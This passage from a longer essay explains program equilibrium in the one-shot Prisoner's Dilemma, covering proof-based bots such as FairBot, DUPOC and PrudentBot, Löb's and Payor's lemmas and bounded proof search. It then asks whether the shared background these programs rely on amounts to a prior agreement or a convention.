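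2. Joining the record to the proof of Ψ(k) gives a proof that the copies cooperate. Its length is a small multiple of √k, which is less than k once k is large.
3. DUPOC(k) finds any such proof and cooperates. So if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, the copies cooperate. But that is exactly Ψ(k), so the system has now proved Ψ(k).
4. Steps 1 to 3 work for all large k at once, so the system can write them out as a single general proof with a fixed number of characters. To get a proof of Ψ(k) for one particular k, it fills in the number, which adds roughly as many characters as k has digits.
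5. For large k this proof is shorter than √k characters. The condition in Ψ(k) is therefore true, and the copies cooperate.

The feared growth does not happen in step 4. If k is a trillion, writing it in binary takes 40 digits, while √k is a million. Raising the limit makes far more room for the proof than the proof needs. Nobody has worked out whether a trillion is enough, because that depends on the length of the general proof. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

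A short proof may still take a long time to find, because going through all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first. If the first string it tries is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, it finishes in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that DUPOC could run on an ordinary retail computer with a good search method, but leave this as an open problem.

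Critch also proves that two programs can cooperate even if they differ in more than their wording. Each must cooperate whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof no longer than its own limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two programs that meet this condition cooperate with each other once both limits, which can differ, are above a certain threshold. DUPOC still defects against a program whose cooperation it cannot verify, so anyone who wants its cooperation has a reason to write readable code.

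Critch and colleagues suggest that the result might carry over to human institutions. They draft a "cooperative affidavit", a document stating that two institutions have inspected each other, that each will cooperate once it concludes the other will, and that both will therefore cooperate. The document enforces nothing, and its reasoning is circular. It could still work, but only because the institutions have already adopted policies like DUPOC's, and Critch and colleagues say that adopting them is most of the work. They also warn that greater openness could harm cooperation between institutions that resemble CUPOD and cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. These institutions could come to predict defection and then defect. The suggestion is an analogy, since institutions don't search for formal proofs.

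### Machine-checked results

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, and Critch's relies on assumptions about how efficiently a formal system can check its own proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete system, replaced the assumptions with proofs, and formalised the theory in the language Lean 4. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which doesn't affect their reliability because a small trusted program in Lean checks every step of each proof. An earlier Lean library by Berns covers modal agents, but without limits on proof length.

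In Duclaux and colleagues' system, the record of checking a proof may be much longer than the proof itself, but its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length. They prove that this is enough for the bounded Löb theorem. Two copies of DupocBot, their name for DUPOC, therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

They also settled what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), which Critch and colleagues had left open. With unlimited searches, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, as the table above shows. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for limited searches. The two programs are mirror images, but that wasn't enough to prove that they must make opposite moves, because the labels C and D didn't necessarily play symmetrical roles inside the proof checker.

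Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by making the symmetry exact. They added two symbols to arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that the symbols stand for 0 and 1 without specifying which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So if DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, CupodBot finds the corresponding proof that DupocBot defects, and if one search fails, so does the other. Either way, the programs make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. This holds for every k.

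The formalisation also exposed a mistake in the earlier paper. Critch and colleagues had defined a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", a rule meant to guard against exploitation. They said it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent, as DefectBot does. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because the conditional is true whenever "I cooperate" is false. The program would find that proof and defect. Since a proof of its defection would lead it to defect, Löb's theorem makes its defection provable.

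Some matches remain undecided, including one that looks trivial. In it, one program searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove this within its limit, which requires proving that the other program's search fails. Such a proof may be longer than the limit on that search. Whether it fits within DupocBot's limit is related to an unsolved problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. Löb's theorem helps when a proof would make its own conclusion true, as with two DupocBots, but here the conclusion is true only because the other program's search finds no proof.

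### Payor's lemma and larger groups

With more than two programs, the proof through Löb's theorem becomes harder to follow, because each program reasons about what a second can prove about a third. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a 2023 post, gives a shorter proof using James Payor's lemma that if PA proves □(□x→x)→x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor’s Lemma in Natural Language* explains □x→x as a statement that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. The assumption of the lemma is then that the group will cooperate if it can verify its own trustworthiness. The proof takes six lines:

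1. x→(□x→x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x→□(□x→x), by applying the first two facts about □ to line 1.
3. □(□x→x)→x, by assumption.
4. □x→x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x→x), because PA has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

The proof doesn't need the specially constructed sentence Ψ or the third fact about □. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* points out that it therefore works in a wider range of logics than Löb's theorem does.

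The lemma applies to three programs if each cooperates when it can prove □E→E, where E is the statement that all three cooperate. If all three can prove □E→E, all three cooperate. This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so PA proves E. According to the 2023 post, this argument takes about 6 lines of logic, while one that starts by proving Löb's theorem takes about 18. Three programs also reach cooperation if each looks for a proof that the other two cooperate, but the proof is longer and more deeply nested.

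FairBot looks for a proof that the others cooperate, while a program built on Payor's lemma looks for a proof that the group would cooperate if it could verify that it would (□E→E). With two players, a single formal system and no limit on proof length, both programs make the same moves. This is because, by Löb's theorem, PA proves □E→E only if it proves E, and by the uniqueness theorem, a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves E makes the same moves as FairBot. With limited searches, the two programs can make different moves, because one proof may fit within the limit when the other doesn't. The six-line proof also requires every program to test the same E, so they must all use the same list of group members, which the rules of a program game supply.

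## What two separately written programs must still have in common

Two programmers who write FairBots independently may choose different programming languages, ways of coding texts as numbers, formal systems in which to search for proofs, and perhaps limits on proof length. But the proof that the two FairBots cooperate uses only the fact that each program cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does. A difference between the programs is harmless if PA can still prove this fact about both of them.

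### Languages, numberings and formal systems

The two programs don't need to be written in the same programming language. Tennenholtz invented a special language for the programs in the original work on program equilibrium, and several reviewers of the paper by Critch and colleagues thought that results of this kind required one. Critch and colleagues reply that Peano arithmetic (PA) can describe what any program computes, whatever language it is written in.

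The Gödel numbering, which assigns a number to each text, can also differ. Two CliqueBots written with different numberings defect against each other, because each looks for a number that the other doesn't have. FairBots don't have this problem. "φ has a proof" becomes a different statement about numbers under each numbering, but PA can normally prove the two statements equivalent, because a simple program translates one numbering into the other.

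Even the formal systems can differ. FairBot₁ may search for proofs in a system T₁ and FairBot₂ in a system T₂. According to Barasz and colleagues, the programs still cooperate if there is a third system S such that Löb's theorem holds for S, both T₁ and T₂ prove everything that S proves, and S proves that they do.

Their example uses two systems that contradict each other. T₁ is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", written PA+¬Con(PA), and T₂ is PA+1, which has the extra axiom "PA is consistent". The axiom of T₁ is false, but T₁ doesn't contradict itself. If it did, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", and let S be PA. The argument then runs as follows:

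1. FairBot₁ cooperates if T₁ proves B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if T₂ proves A.
2. Any proof in PA is also a proof in T₁ and in T₂, because each of them only adds an axiom to PA. PA can verify this.
3. PA therefore proves □B→A and □A→B, where □ still means "has a proof in PA".
4. These are the statements from which the earlier proof began, so PA proves A∧B.
5. T₁ and T₂ prove A∧B too, because they contain PA. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

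Neither program uses the axiom on which the two systems disagree.

The containment must be provable in S, not just true. Suppose a programmer makes FairBot reject a proof in PA whenever some shorter string is a PA proof of a contradiction. PA is consistent, so this test never rejects a proof, and the program accepts exactly the proofs that an ordinary FairBot accepts. But PA cannot prove that the test never rejects a proof, so it cannot infer "the program accepts a proof of B" from "B has a proof", and the argument fails at step 2.

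Overlap between the two programs' proof systems is enough for cooperation, but each program's safety from exploitation depends on its own system. An opponent can exploit FairBot₁ with the rule "cooperate if PA proves 0 = 1; otherwise, defect". This opponent defects, because PA does not prove 0 = 1. But T₁ has an axiom that PA is inconsistent, which implies that PA proves 0 = 1, so T₁ proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot₁ finds this proof, cooperates and gets 0. A programmer who wants an unexploitable program therefore needs a sound system, whatever system the other programmer has chosen.

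### Programs that test for defection

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which one could describe as "cooperating" with its host by not mutating into something worse, though nobody would infect their friends in return.

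Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two searches both succeed:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, because PA+1 can prove that it defects against DefectBot. PA can prove that this PA+1 proof exists, so it can also prove that FairBot passes. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot follows the same rule, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. The same argument shows that two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

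The test involving DefectBot needs the stronger system. If PrudentBot searched for both proofs in PA, it would defect against an exact copy of itself. The copy would defect against DefectBot, but only because it found no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency, so each program would fail the other's test.

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cannot replace the test with a question about how the opponent treats PrudentBot itself. Suppose a modal agent considers only what PA can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

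To cooperate with PrudentBot, a program needs more than a formal system that overlaps with PrudentBot's. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+3 instead of PA cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, because both systems contain PA. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PrudentBot uses PA+1 to test whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Proving that this FairBot does so requires proving that PA+3 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. A PrudentBot that ran the test in PA+4 would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a much higher proof level for this test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without any loss of safety.

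No fixed level is high enough for every partner, as Barasz and colleagues show with a family of programs called WaitFairBot. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. PA+0 is PA itself. FairBot and WaitFairBot₀ defect against each other, even though anyone who accepts PA will think the consistency condition makes no difference. WaitFairBot₀ cooperates only if PA is consistent, so a proof in PA that it cooperates would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent. No such proof exists, so FairBot defects. PA then cannot prove that FairBot cooperates, so WaitFairBot₀ defects too.

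A FairBot that searches in PA+1 does cooperate with WaitFairBot₀, but a programmer can always choose a larger K. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They only outline the proof, but the numbered worlds of the Kripke model make it short:

1. "PA+K is consistent" is false in worlds 0 to K. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects in all these worlds, whatever its opponent is.
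2. Take a modal agent that really defects against DefectBot. It does so in every world above some number n. Suppose K is larger than n.
3. The agent's move in world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot_K behaves exactly like DefectBot. The agent therefore defects in world K.
4. In every world above K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if the agent cooperates in world K. Since the agent doesn't, WaitFairBot_K defects in every world.

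FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so the result applies to them at any proof level. Two programmers can therefore each write a program that cooperates only if it proves the other will, using systems that both contain PA, and still get mutual defection because the programs' proof levels are incompatible.

Some programs punish behaviour that others reward. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally. This is a plausible judgement about what people will write, but no theorem supports it.

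### Limits on proof length

When programs search only proofs up to a certain length, their limits can differ as long as both exceed the threshold in Critch's theorem. If one program's limit is too low, that program finds no proof and defects. The other program then cannot prove that its opponent cooperates, so it also defects, however high its own limit is.

The limits also cannot be too unequal unless the programs allow for it. Suppose program A searches proofs of up to a million characters, and the code of program B contains a limit written out in two million digits. A statement about B has to include that number, so A cannot write down the claim it needs to prove. For this reason, each program in Critch's theorem has an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code.

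Even the formal system's notation for numbers matters. Textbook versions of PA represent 5 as a zero preceded by five copies of a symbol meaning "the next number after". In that notation the number k takes more than k symbols, so a proof of k characters can't contain a statement that mentions k. Critch therefore requires a compact notation such as binary. Critch also requires a system that allows abbreviations, but Duclaux and colleagues managed without them.

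In the theorems of Critch and of Duclaux and colleagues, both programs search for proofs in the same formal system, so these theorems don't show that programs with limited searches can cooperate across different systems. Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems hold for limited searches with the right parameters. Eight years later, however, Critch and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether existing logic could provide limited versions of all the modal agents.

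PrudentBot shows that this caution was justified. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that runs both of its proof searches within the same limit k. Whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot, for large k, depends on the same open problem that left one of DupocBot's other matches undecided. To cooperate, it needs a proof of at most k characters that another search, also limited to k characters, finds nothing. Such a proof always exists, because the formal system can check every candidate string, but it may be far longer than k. Logicians have shown that it must be at least as long as some fixed root of k, which doesn't settle whether it fits within the limit. If it doesn't fit, two PrudentBots defect against each other. With unlimited searches, moving to PA+1 solves the problem, but with limited searches, as Duclaux and colleagues put it, there is "only a larger budget".

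### Proof meets simulation

All these programs use proofs, but Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that an opponent can use a completely different method. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result never finishes against a copy of itself. The *ε-grounded FairBot*, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, solves this problem with a small change. It cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move.

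When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other in turn until one of them randomly cooperates outright. This takes about 1/ε rounds on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. The programs then copy that move back through all the simulations, so both cooperate. The drawback is that the program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5, so a player who submits DefectBot against this program averages 1 + 3ε. This is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε is above 2/3.

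Now suppose one player submits an ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits DUPOC, the FairBot based on proof. Let A be "DUPOC cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot" and let B be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC". PA proves the following:

1. □B→A, from DUPOC's code.
2. A→B, from the code of the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move.
3. □B→B, from lines 1 and 2.
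4. B, by Löb's theorem.

DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot both find the proof of B and cooperate. The proof has to account for randomness, which Oesterheld represents as an infinite string of random bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. The proof in PA can then be split into the case where those bits are all 0 and the case where they aren't, and B follows from A in both.

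Only DUPOC uses a formal system here, so it has no other system to overlap with. The ε-grounded FairBot needs no logic, but it needs enough computing time to run DUPOC's proof search.

Oesterheld proves that any two of the programs DUPOC, the ε-grounded FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other. CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It doesn't need Löb's theorem against the ε-grounded FairBot, because that statement follows directly from its opponent's code. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

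The list includes PrudentBot only in a modified form. The original version would defect against the ε-grounded FairBot because that program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld lets PrudentBot accept any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates. One with θ = 0.99 defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates only 5 per cent of the time. The programmers don't have to choose matching numbers, but their programs won't cooperate with each other if θ is too high for the chosen ε.

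This result shows that programs can cooperate even when they differ in template as well as wording, since the four programs follow four different rules. Within this group, each program cooperates when it can verify, by proof or by simulation, that the other cooperates. PrudentBot does so only because the others also pass its test involving DefectBot. It still defects against CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to verify. CUPOD instead cooperates when it has no proof of defection, and DUPOC defects against it.

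### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems apply to the code each program receives. If a player shows FairBot's code but runs DefectBot, the opposing FairBot finds a valid proof about the wrong program, cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. Critch and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every program carries a valid copy of its own source code.

Duclaux and colleagues study a more general model in which a program may receive only partial information about its opponent. They say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if the player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither picks a program at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing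 a program on sample inputs doesn't solve the problem if a player can write a program that behaves differently on other inputs. A proof search can only begin with the text it receives, so the guarantee that this text is the opponent's real code has to come from outside the proof search.

Each program must also be able to turn the other's text into statements of arithmetic. In the paper by Critch and colleagues, a function called proof_checker takes the opponent's source code and a string, and decides whether the string is a valid proof about that code. The paper does not implement this function. A text in BASIC determines what a computer will do only together with the rules of BASIC. So two programmers can use different languages, but each one's checker needs a correct description of the other's language. If the description is wrong, the proofs the checker accepts will be about a different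 program from the one submitted.

Critch and colleagues acknowledge that a checker will be slower if it accepts more varied implementations. They leave open how much two working versions of DUPOC could differ and still finish on an ordinary computer. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld wonders which programs one can prove things about in practice, and he and Filan both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for parties with good beliefs about each other. Critch and colleagues also list what a reasoner that doesn't use formal logic would need for their results to carry over. It must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources needed to produce them.

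Both programmers must also mean the same thing by cooperation. Oesterheld points out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proof. Suppose two programmers both intend to write DUPOC, but one mixes up C and D and writes CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues' result implies that the correct program plays D and the mixed-up program plays C, whatever limit on proof length they share. The programmer who mixed up the labels gets 0 and the other gets 5.

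The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma make such a mistake easy to avoid, but those in the game of the two companies don't determine whether "cooperation" means B or S.

The table sorts these ingredients by how much the two programs must share.

| Ingredient | Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | May differ | Each checker has a correct description of the other program's language |
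| Gödel numbering | May differ | The systems can prove that one numbering translates into the other |
| Limit on proof length | May differ | Both limits exceed a threshold, with room to write statements about the other program |
| Method of checking | May differ | Proved for DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot |
| Formal system, if both use proofs | Must overlap | Both contain a system in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove that they contain it |
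| Proof level | Must overlap | Each program's system is strong enough for what it has to prove about the other |
| Tolerance for cooperating with DefectBot | Must overlap | For PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, θ is at most 1 − ε |
| Template | Must overlap | Each program answers verified cooperation with cooperation, provided the other passes any further test it sets |
| Code shown and code run | Must match | Someone or something guarantees this from outside |
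| Meaning of the actions | Must match | Both programs treat the same actions as cooperation |

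## Whether the shared background counts as a prior agreement

Two programmers who have never spoken can each write a FairBot, and the two programs will cooperate. But they cooperate only because they already have a good deal in common. Sceptics conclude that the programmers had in effect agreed on a procedure before they started. Written out, the argument is:

1. Programs that rely on proof cooperate only if they share certain ingredients, such as overlapping formal systems, compatible templates and the same meaning for "cooperate".
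2. Each of these ingredients could have been different.
3. If two parties share something that could have been different, they must have coordinated on it.
4. Coordinating on the ingredients of a cooperation procedure amounts to following a meta-protocol.
5. The programmers therefore had a meta-protocol before their programs met, and proof did not remove the need for one.

Premise 1 is well supported, because the theorems hold only under such conditions and some pairs of programs fail to cooperate when one condition is missing.

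A defender can still point out that two CliqueBots must have the same text, while the programs of Barasz and colleagues can differ in any way that leaves the relevant facts about them provable. The programmers therefore have less to argue about. They might dispute a shared text that favours one side, but they have no reason to dispute each other's variable names.

Sceptics can answer that some overlap remains, and nobody has a good measure of how much smaller it is. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls a game theorist at a conference who found it strange that researchers in the field claimed robustness without formally defining it. Oesterheld agrees that the notion is only intuitive. Defining a robust program as one that responds to its opponent's behaviour and ignores its text does not separate the two cleanly. As Filan points out, two differently worded CliqueBots also behave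 differently, since each cooperates with itself and defects against the other. Comparing them only on opponents that ignore wording would make the definition circular, unless it started from a simple program that everyone accepts as impartial.

### Could the ingredients have been different?

Premise 2 is true of templates. CUPOD is as easy to write as FairBot, and two CUPODs defect against each other.

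The choice of formal system is less clearly a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most theories that trace something to convention hold that there were alternatives that were in some sense equally good. A programmer could replace PA with a standard system of set theory, but that system can prove everything PA proves about numbers, so the overlap would remain. To avoid the overlap, the programmer would have to choose a system too weak to reason about programs in general or tamper with the proof checker, and neither is an equally good alternative.

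Syverson (2002) would not accept this exception. In a book on logic and game theory, Syverson argues that logical consequence is a convention among the people who use logic, and explains conventions as equilibria of a game. On this view, even the rules FairBot uses to get from one line of a proof to the next could have been different.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1936, using an idea from Lewis Carroll, that logic cannot have begun with an explicit agreement. There are infinitely many logical truths, but people can lay down only finitely many statements, so they need logic to derive the rest. Declaring that a rule of inference always leads from truths to truths doesn't remove this need, because people need another rule to draw any conclusion from the declaration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that any conventions behind logic must be implicit in what people do,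 and it cites Jared Warren's attempt to describe such implicit rules.

Quine's regress has the same form as the regress of meta-protocols, because in both, every stated rule seems to need a further rule for applying it. The regress ends when somebody applies a rule without consulting another. A proof checker does this whenever it runs. Its code takes it from one line to the next without any agreement about how to follow that code.

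### Convention without agreement

Premise 3 is the weakest. Philosophers have examined the same assumption in a dispute about language. Words could have had other meanings, so it seems natural to call their meanings conventions, and to think of conventions as agreements. Quine and Morton White objected that nobody ever agreed to the rules of language, and that people would have needed a language to make the first agreement.

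The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that conventions don't have to begin with agreements. In one of his examples, a telephone call cuts off and both people want to talk again, which they can do if exactly one of them calls back. Neither much minds who does it, so each tries to work out what the other will do. If, where they live, the original caller usually calls back, each will expect that and act on it. These expectations keep the practice going because neither person would gain by being the only one to depart from it. David Hume had already described two people rowing a boat who keep the same rhythm without promising each other anything.

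Hume also used this idea against Thomas Hobbes, who explained government as the product of a contract. Hume held that promises and contracts are themselves conventions, so they cannot be the basis of all other conventions. The same point applies to the regress of meta-protocols. If people share the practice of agreeing without having agreed to it, the series of agreements has to end in something other than an agreement.

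A sceptic might say that the programmers have a *tacit* agreement, meaning that things are as if they had agreed. John Locke applied this notion to governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to say in exactly which respects things are as if an agreement had taken place. Two programmers who both learned PA from textbooks share it for the same kind of reason they share a language. They made no promise to each other, and neither would wrong the other by switching to a different system.

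Lewis's account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), but it has critics, including Henry Jackman. A convention about the word "cat" requires each speaker to intend to use it for a certain sort of thing as long as others do. Drawing on work by Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, Jackman argues that speakers can form such intentions only if they already share a language. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain where language came from, but it doesn't help the sceptic about FairBot. The sceptic needs to show that shared things come from coordination, and if Jackman is right, a shared language comes before any coordination on the meanings of words.

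Two programmers might therefore come to share an ingredient in at least three ways. They might negotiate it, they might both follow a convention that neither negotiated, or each might work it out alone because it is a fact that doesn't depend on what the other expects. The table matches each ingredient to the way that fits it best.

| Ingredient | How the programmers can come to share it | Reason |
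|---|---|---|
| Translation between Gödel numberings | Fact | Either programmer can prove that the translation works |
| Large enough limit on proof length | Fact | Any limit above the threshold will do, though nobody has calculated the threshold |
| Basic arithmetic inside both formal systems | Fact, or convention if Syverson is right | Reasoning about programs requires it |
| Meaning of "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Fact | The payoffs show which action it is |
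| Description of each programming language | Convention | Its users already follow the same rules, and outsiders can learn them |
| Proof level | Convention | No level suits every partner, but PA is the customary starting point |
| Values of θ and ε | Convention | Many pairs of values work, and none is the uniquely correct one |
| Template | Convention | It pays off only if others write programs that respond to it |
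| Match between code shown and code run | Negotiation, or enforcement from outside | Either programmer could gain by cheating |

The last row gives the sceptic the most support. A convention in Lewis's sense sustains itself because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. But a programmer who shows FairBot's code and runs DefectBot gets 5 instead of 3, so mutual expectations will not keep the programmers honest. Someone has to check the code or punish fraud. Proof does not supply that arrangement, so the programmers or their employers have to accept it or live under an authority that imposes it.

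Premise 4 fails for some of the other rows, because much of the shared background doesn't choose a protocol. The two companies could argue for P or for Q in the same language, and a proof in PA can be about a program that follows either. But the template "cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates" is itself a protocol, so two programmers who both use it share a protocol. Even then, if they came to share it through convention, they didn't need a further procedure for choosing it, so the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow.

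### What the environment may supply

Researchers designing proof-based programs that can bargain have argued about how much shared background to allow. In an online discussion of one such design, participants discussed having each program know in advance which outcomes the other considers fair. One objected that this required too much prior coordination. Another asked what harm it would do, since the programs already had to follow a particular protocol and share a source of randomness.

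The proposed standard is that all the information the programs need for coordination should be in their environment and should not depend on who the parties are. The programs should work out everything else by reasoning about each other, as two FairBots in different programming languages do. They may rely on a natural ordering of the possible payoffs if it stands out to both as a focal point. They may also generate random bits together, because that action is available in the environment. They may not start out knowing each other's standards of fairness, because a full description of those standards could take an unlimited amount of information, and nothing in the environment reveals it.

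This rule excludes anything that two particular parties would have to settle with each other, and it allows facts and existing conventions. The rule is reasonable but can be hard to apply. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that sharing a source of randomness, such as dice, is not enough. The two parties also need the same way of reading the dice, and choosing one is much like the problem they wanted the dice to solve.

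Research on *zero-shot coordination*, in which separately trained AI systems must work together when they first meet, explicitly treats part of the shared background as an agreement. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), the standard formulation lets the players agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for actions, observations or states of the environment. The agreed algorithm represents a common general approach to such problems, and the separate training represents the independent decisions that people make. The template in a program game plays much the same role as the algorithm. Even after agreeing on the algorithm, the players still have a difficult problem to solve.

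How much a shared environment can help parties agree depends partly on whether their interests conflict. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea of focal points, imagined two army commanders who each want to stop advancing without a fight. A river between them may be the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one side with the better land. Schelling thought a rational player would accept a focal point that favoured the opponent because each player would expect the other to act on it.

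Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) explain in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* that experiments support this only in part. In a study by Crawford and colleagues, two players each chose X or Y and got money only if they chose the same one. When each player got $5 for any match, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When one player instead got $5.10 for matching on X and $5 for matching on Y, and the other got the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that players would achieve by tossing coins. With $6 or $10 in place of $5.10, the rate was 46 or 47 per cent.

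Other cues work better. Cooper and colleagues studied a game in which two players preferred different outcomes, each worth 600 points to the player who preferred it and 200 to the other. Pairs reached the outcome that favoured the first player only 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when the first player moved earlier, even though the second still could not see the move. The order of moves gave both players a reason to expect the same outcome.

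Two cues can also compete. In an experiment by Mehta and colleagues, pairs of players pooled their cards to make a set of four aces worth £10, and each player then claimed a share. If the two claims came to more than £10, they had no agreement. When each player had contributed two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one player had contributed three aces and the other one, only about half of the players asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, and 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50. An equal split and a split in proportion to the aces both stood out, and players differed in which they followed.

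In the game of the two companies, the outcome with the larger total is also the more unequal one, so efficiency and equality favour different outcomes. Isoni and colleagues know of no experiment on games with this structure. The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier in this respect, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that is fair, efficient and better for both players than mutual defection.

### Are such programs too unusual?

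Programmers might have no good reason to want a convention of writing programs that answer provable cooperation with cooperation, even if they could rely on one. A reader raised this objection online against the group programs based on Payor's lemma, each of which cooperates if it can prove □E→E, where E means "everyone in the group cooperates".

The rule seems to make a program cooperate if it proves that nobody could prove cooperation. If a program could prove that E has no proof, it would have proved □E false. An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the program could also prove □E→E, and it would then cooperate. The reader thought this trait selfless and self-destructive, and asked why an agent would adopt or keep it.

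This situation never arises when the programs search for proofs without limit, because PA can't prove that a statement has no proof without also proving its own consistency. The answer is less complete for programs with limited searches, because a system can sometimes prove that a statement has no proof *below a certain length*. This causes trouble only if that proof fits within the program's own limit.

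A related rule for two players looks more like ordinary self-interest. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B "the second program cooperates". The first program cooperates if it can prove □A→B, which means roughly "if I cooperate in a way that others can verify, my opponent will cooperate too". Against DefectBot, B is false, so the program would have to prove that A has no proof. PA can't prove this, so the program defects. If the second program follows the corresponding rule, the numbered worlds of the Kripke model show that both cooperate:

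1. In world 0 every statement has a proof, so both programs cooperate.
2. In world 1 each program needs its condition to be true in world 0. The first program's condition is □A→B, which is true there because B is. The second program's condition is true for the same reason, so both cooperate again.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later world.

These programs are not selfless, but they are still unusual, because few negotiators, human or artificial, choose their actions by searching for proofs in arithmetic. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which proposes a learning algorithm for repeated games, describes the proof-based results as the strongest so far on cooperation of this kind but "of very limited scope".

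A defender can reply that a programmer doesn't need to wait for the convention to exist, because a program that opponents can't exploit is safe to adopt alone. Suppose everyone submits either DefectBot or FairBot. Two FairBots get 3 each, and every other pair gets 1 each. A programmer who switches from DefectBot to FairBot never loses, and gains 2 whenever the opponent is also a FairBot. In an example Lewis takes from Rousseau, several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit, and then those who stay get nothing to eat. The first programmer to write FairBot doesn't run that risk if the formal system is sound and the opponent's code is genuine.

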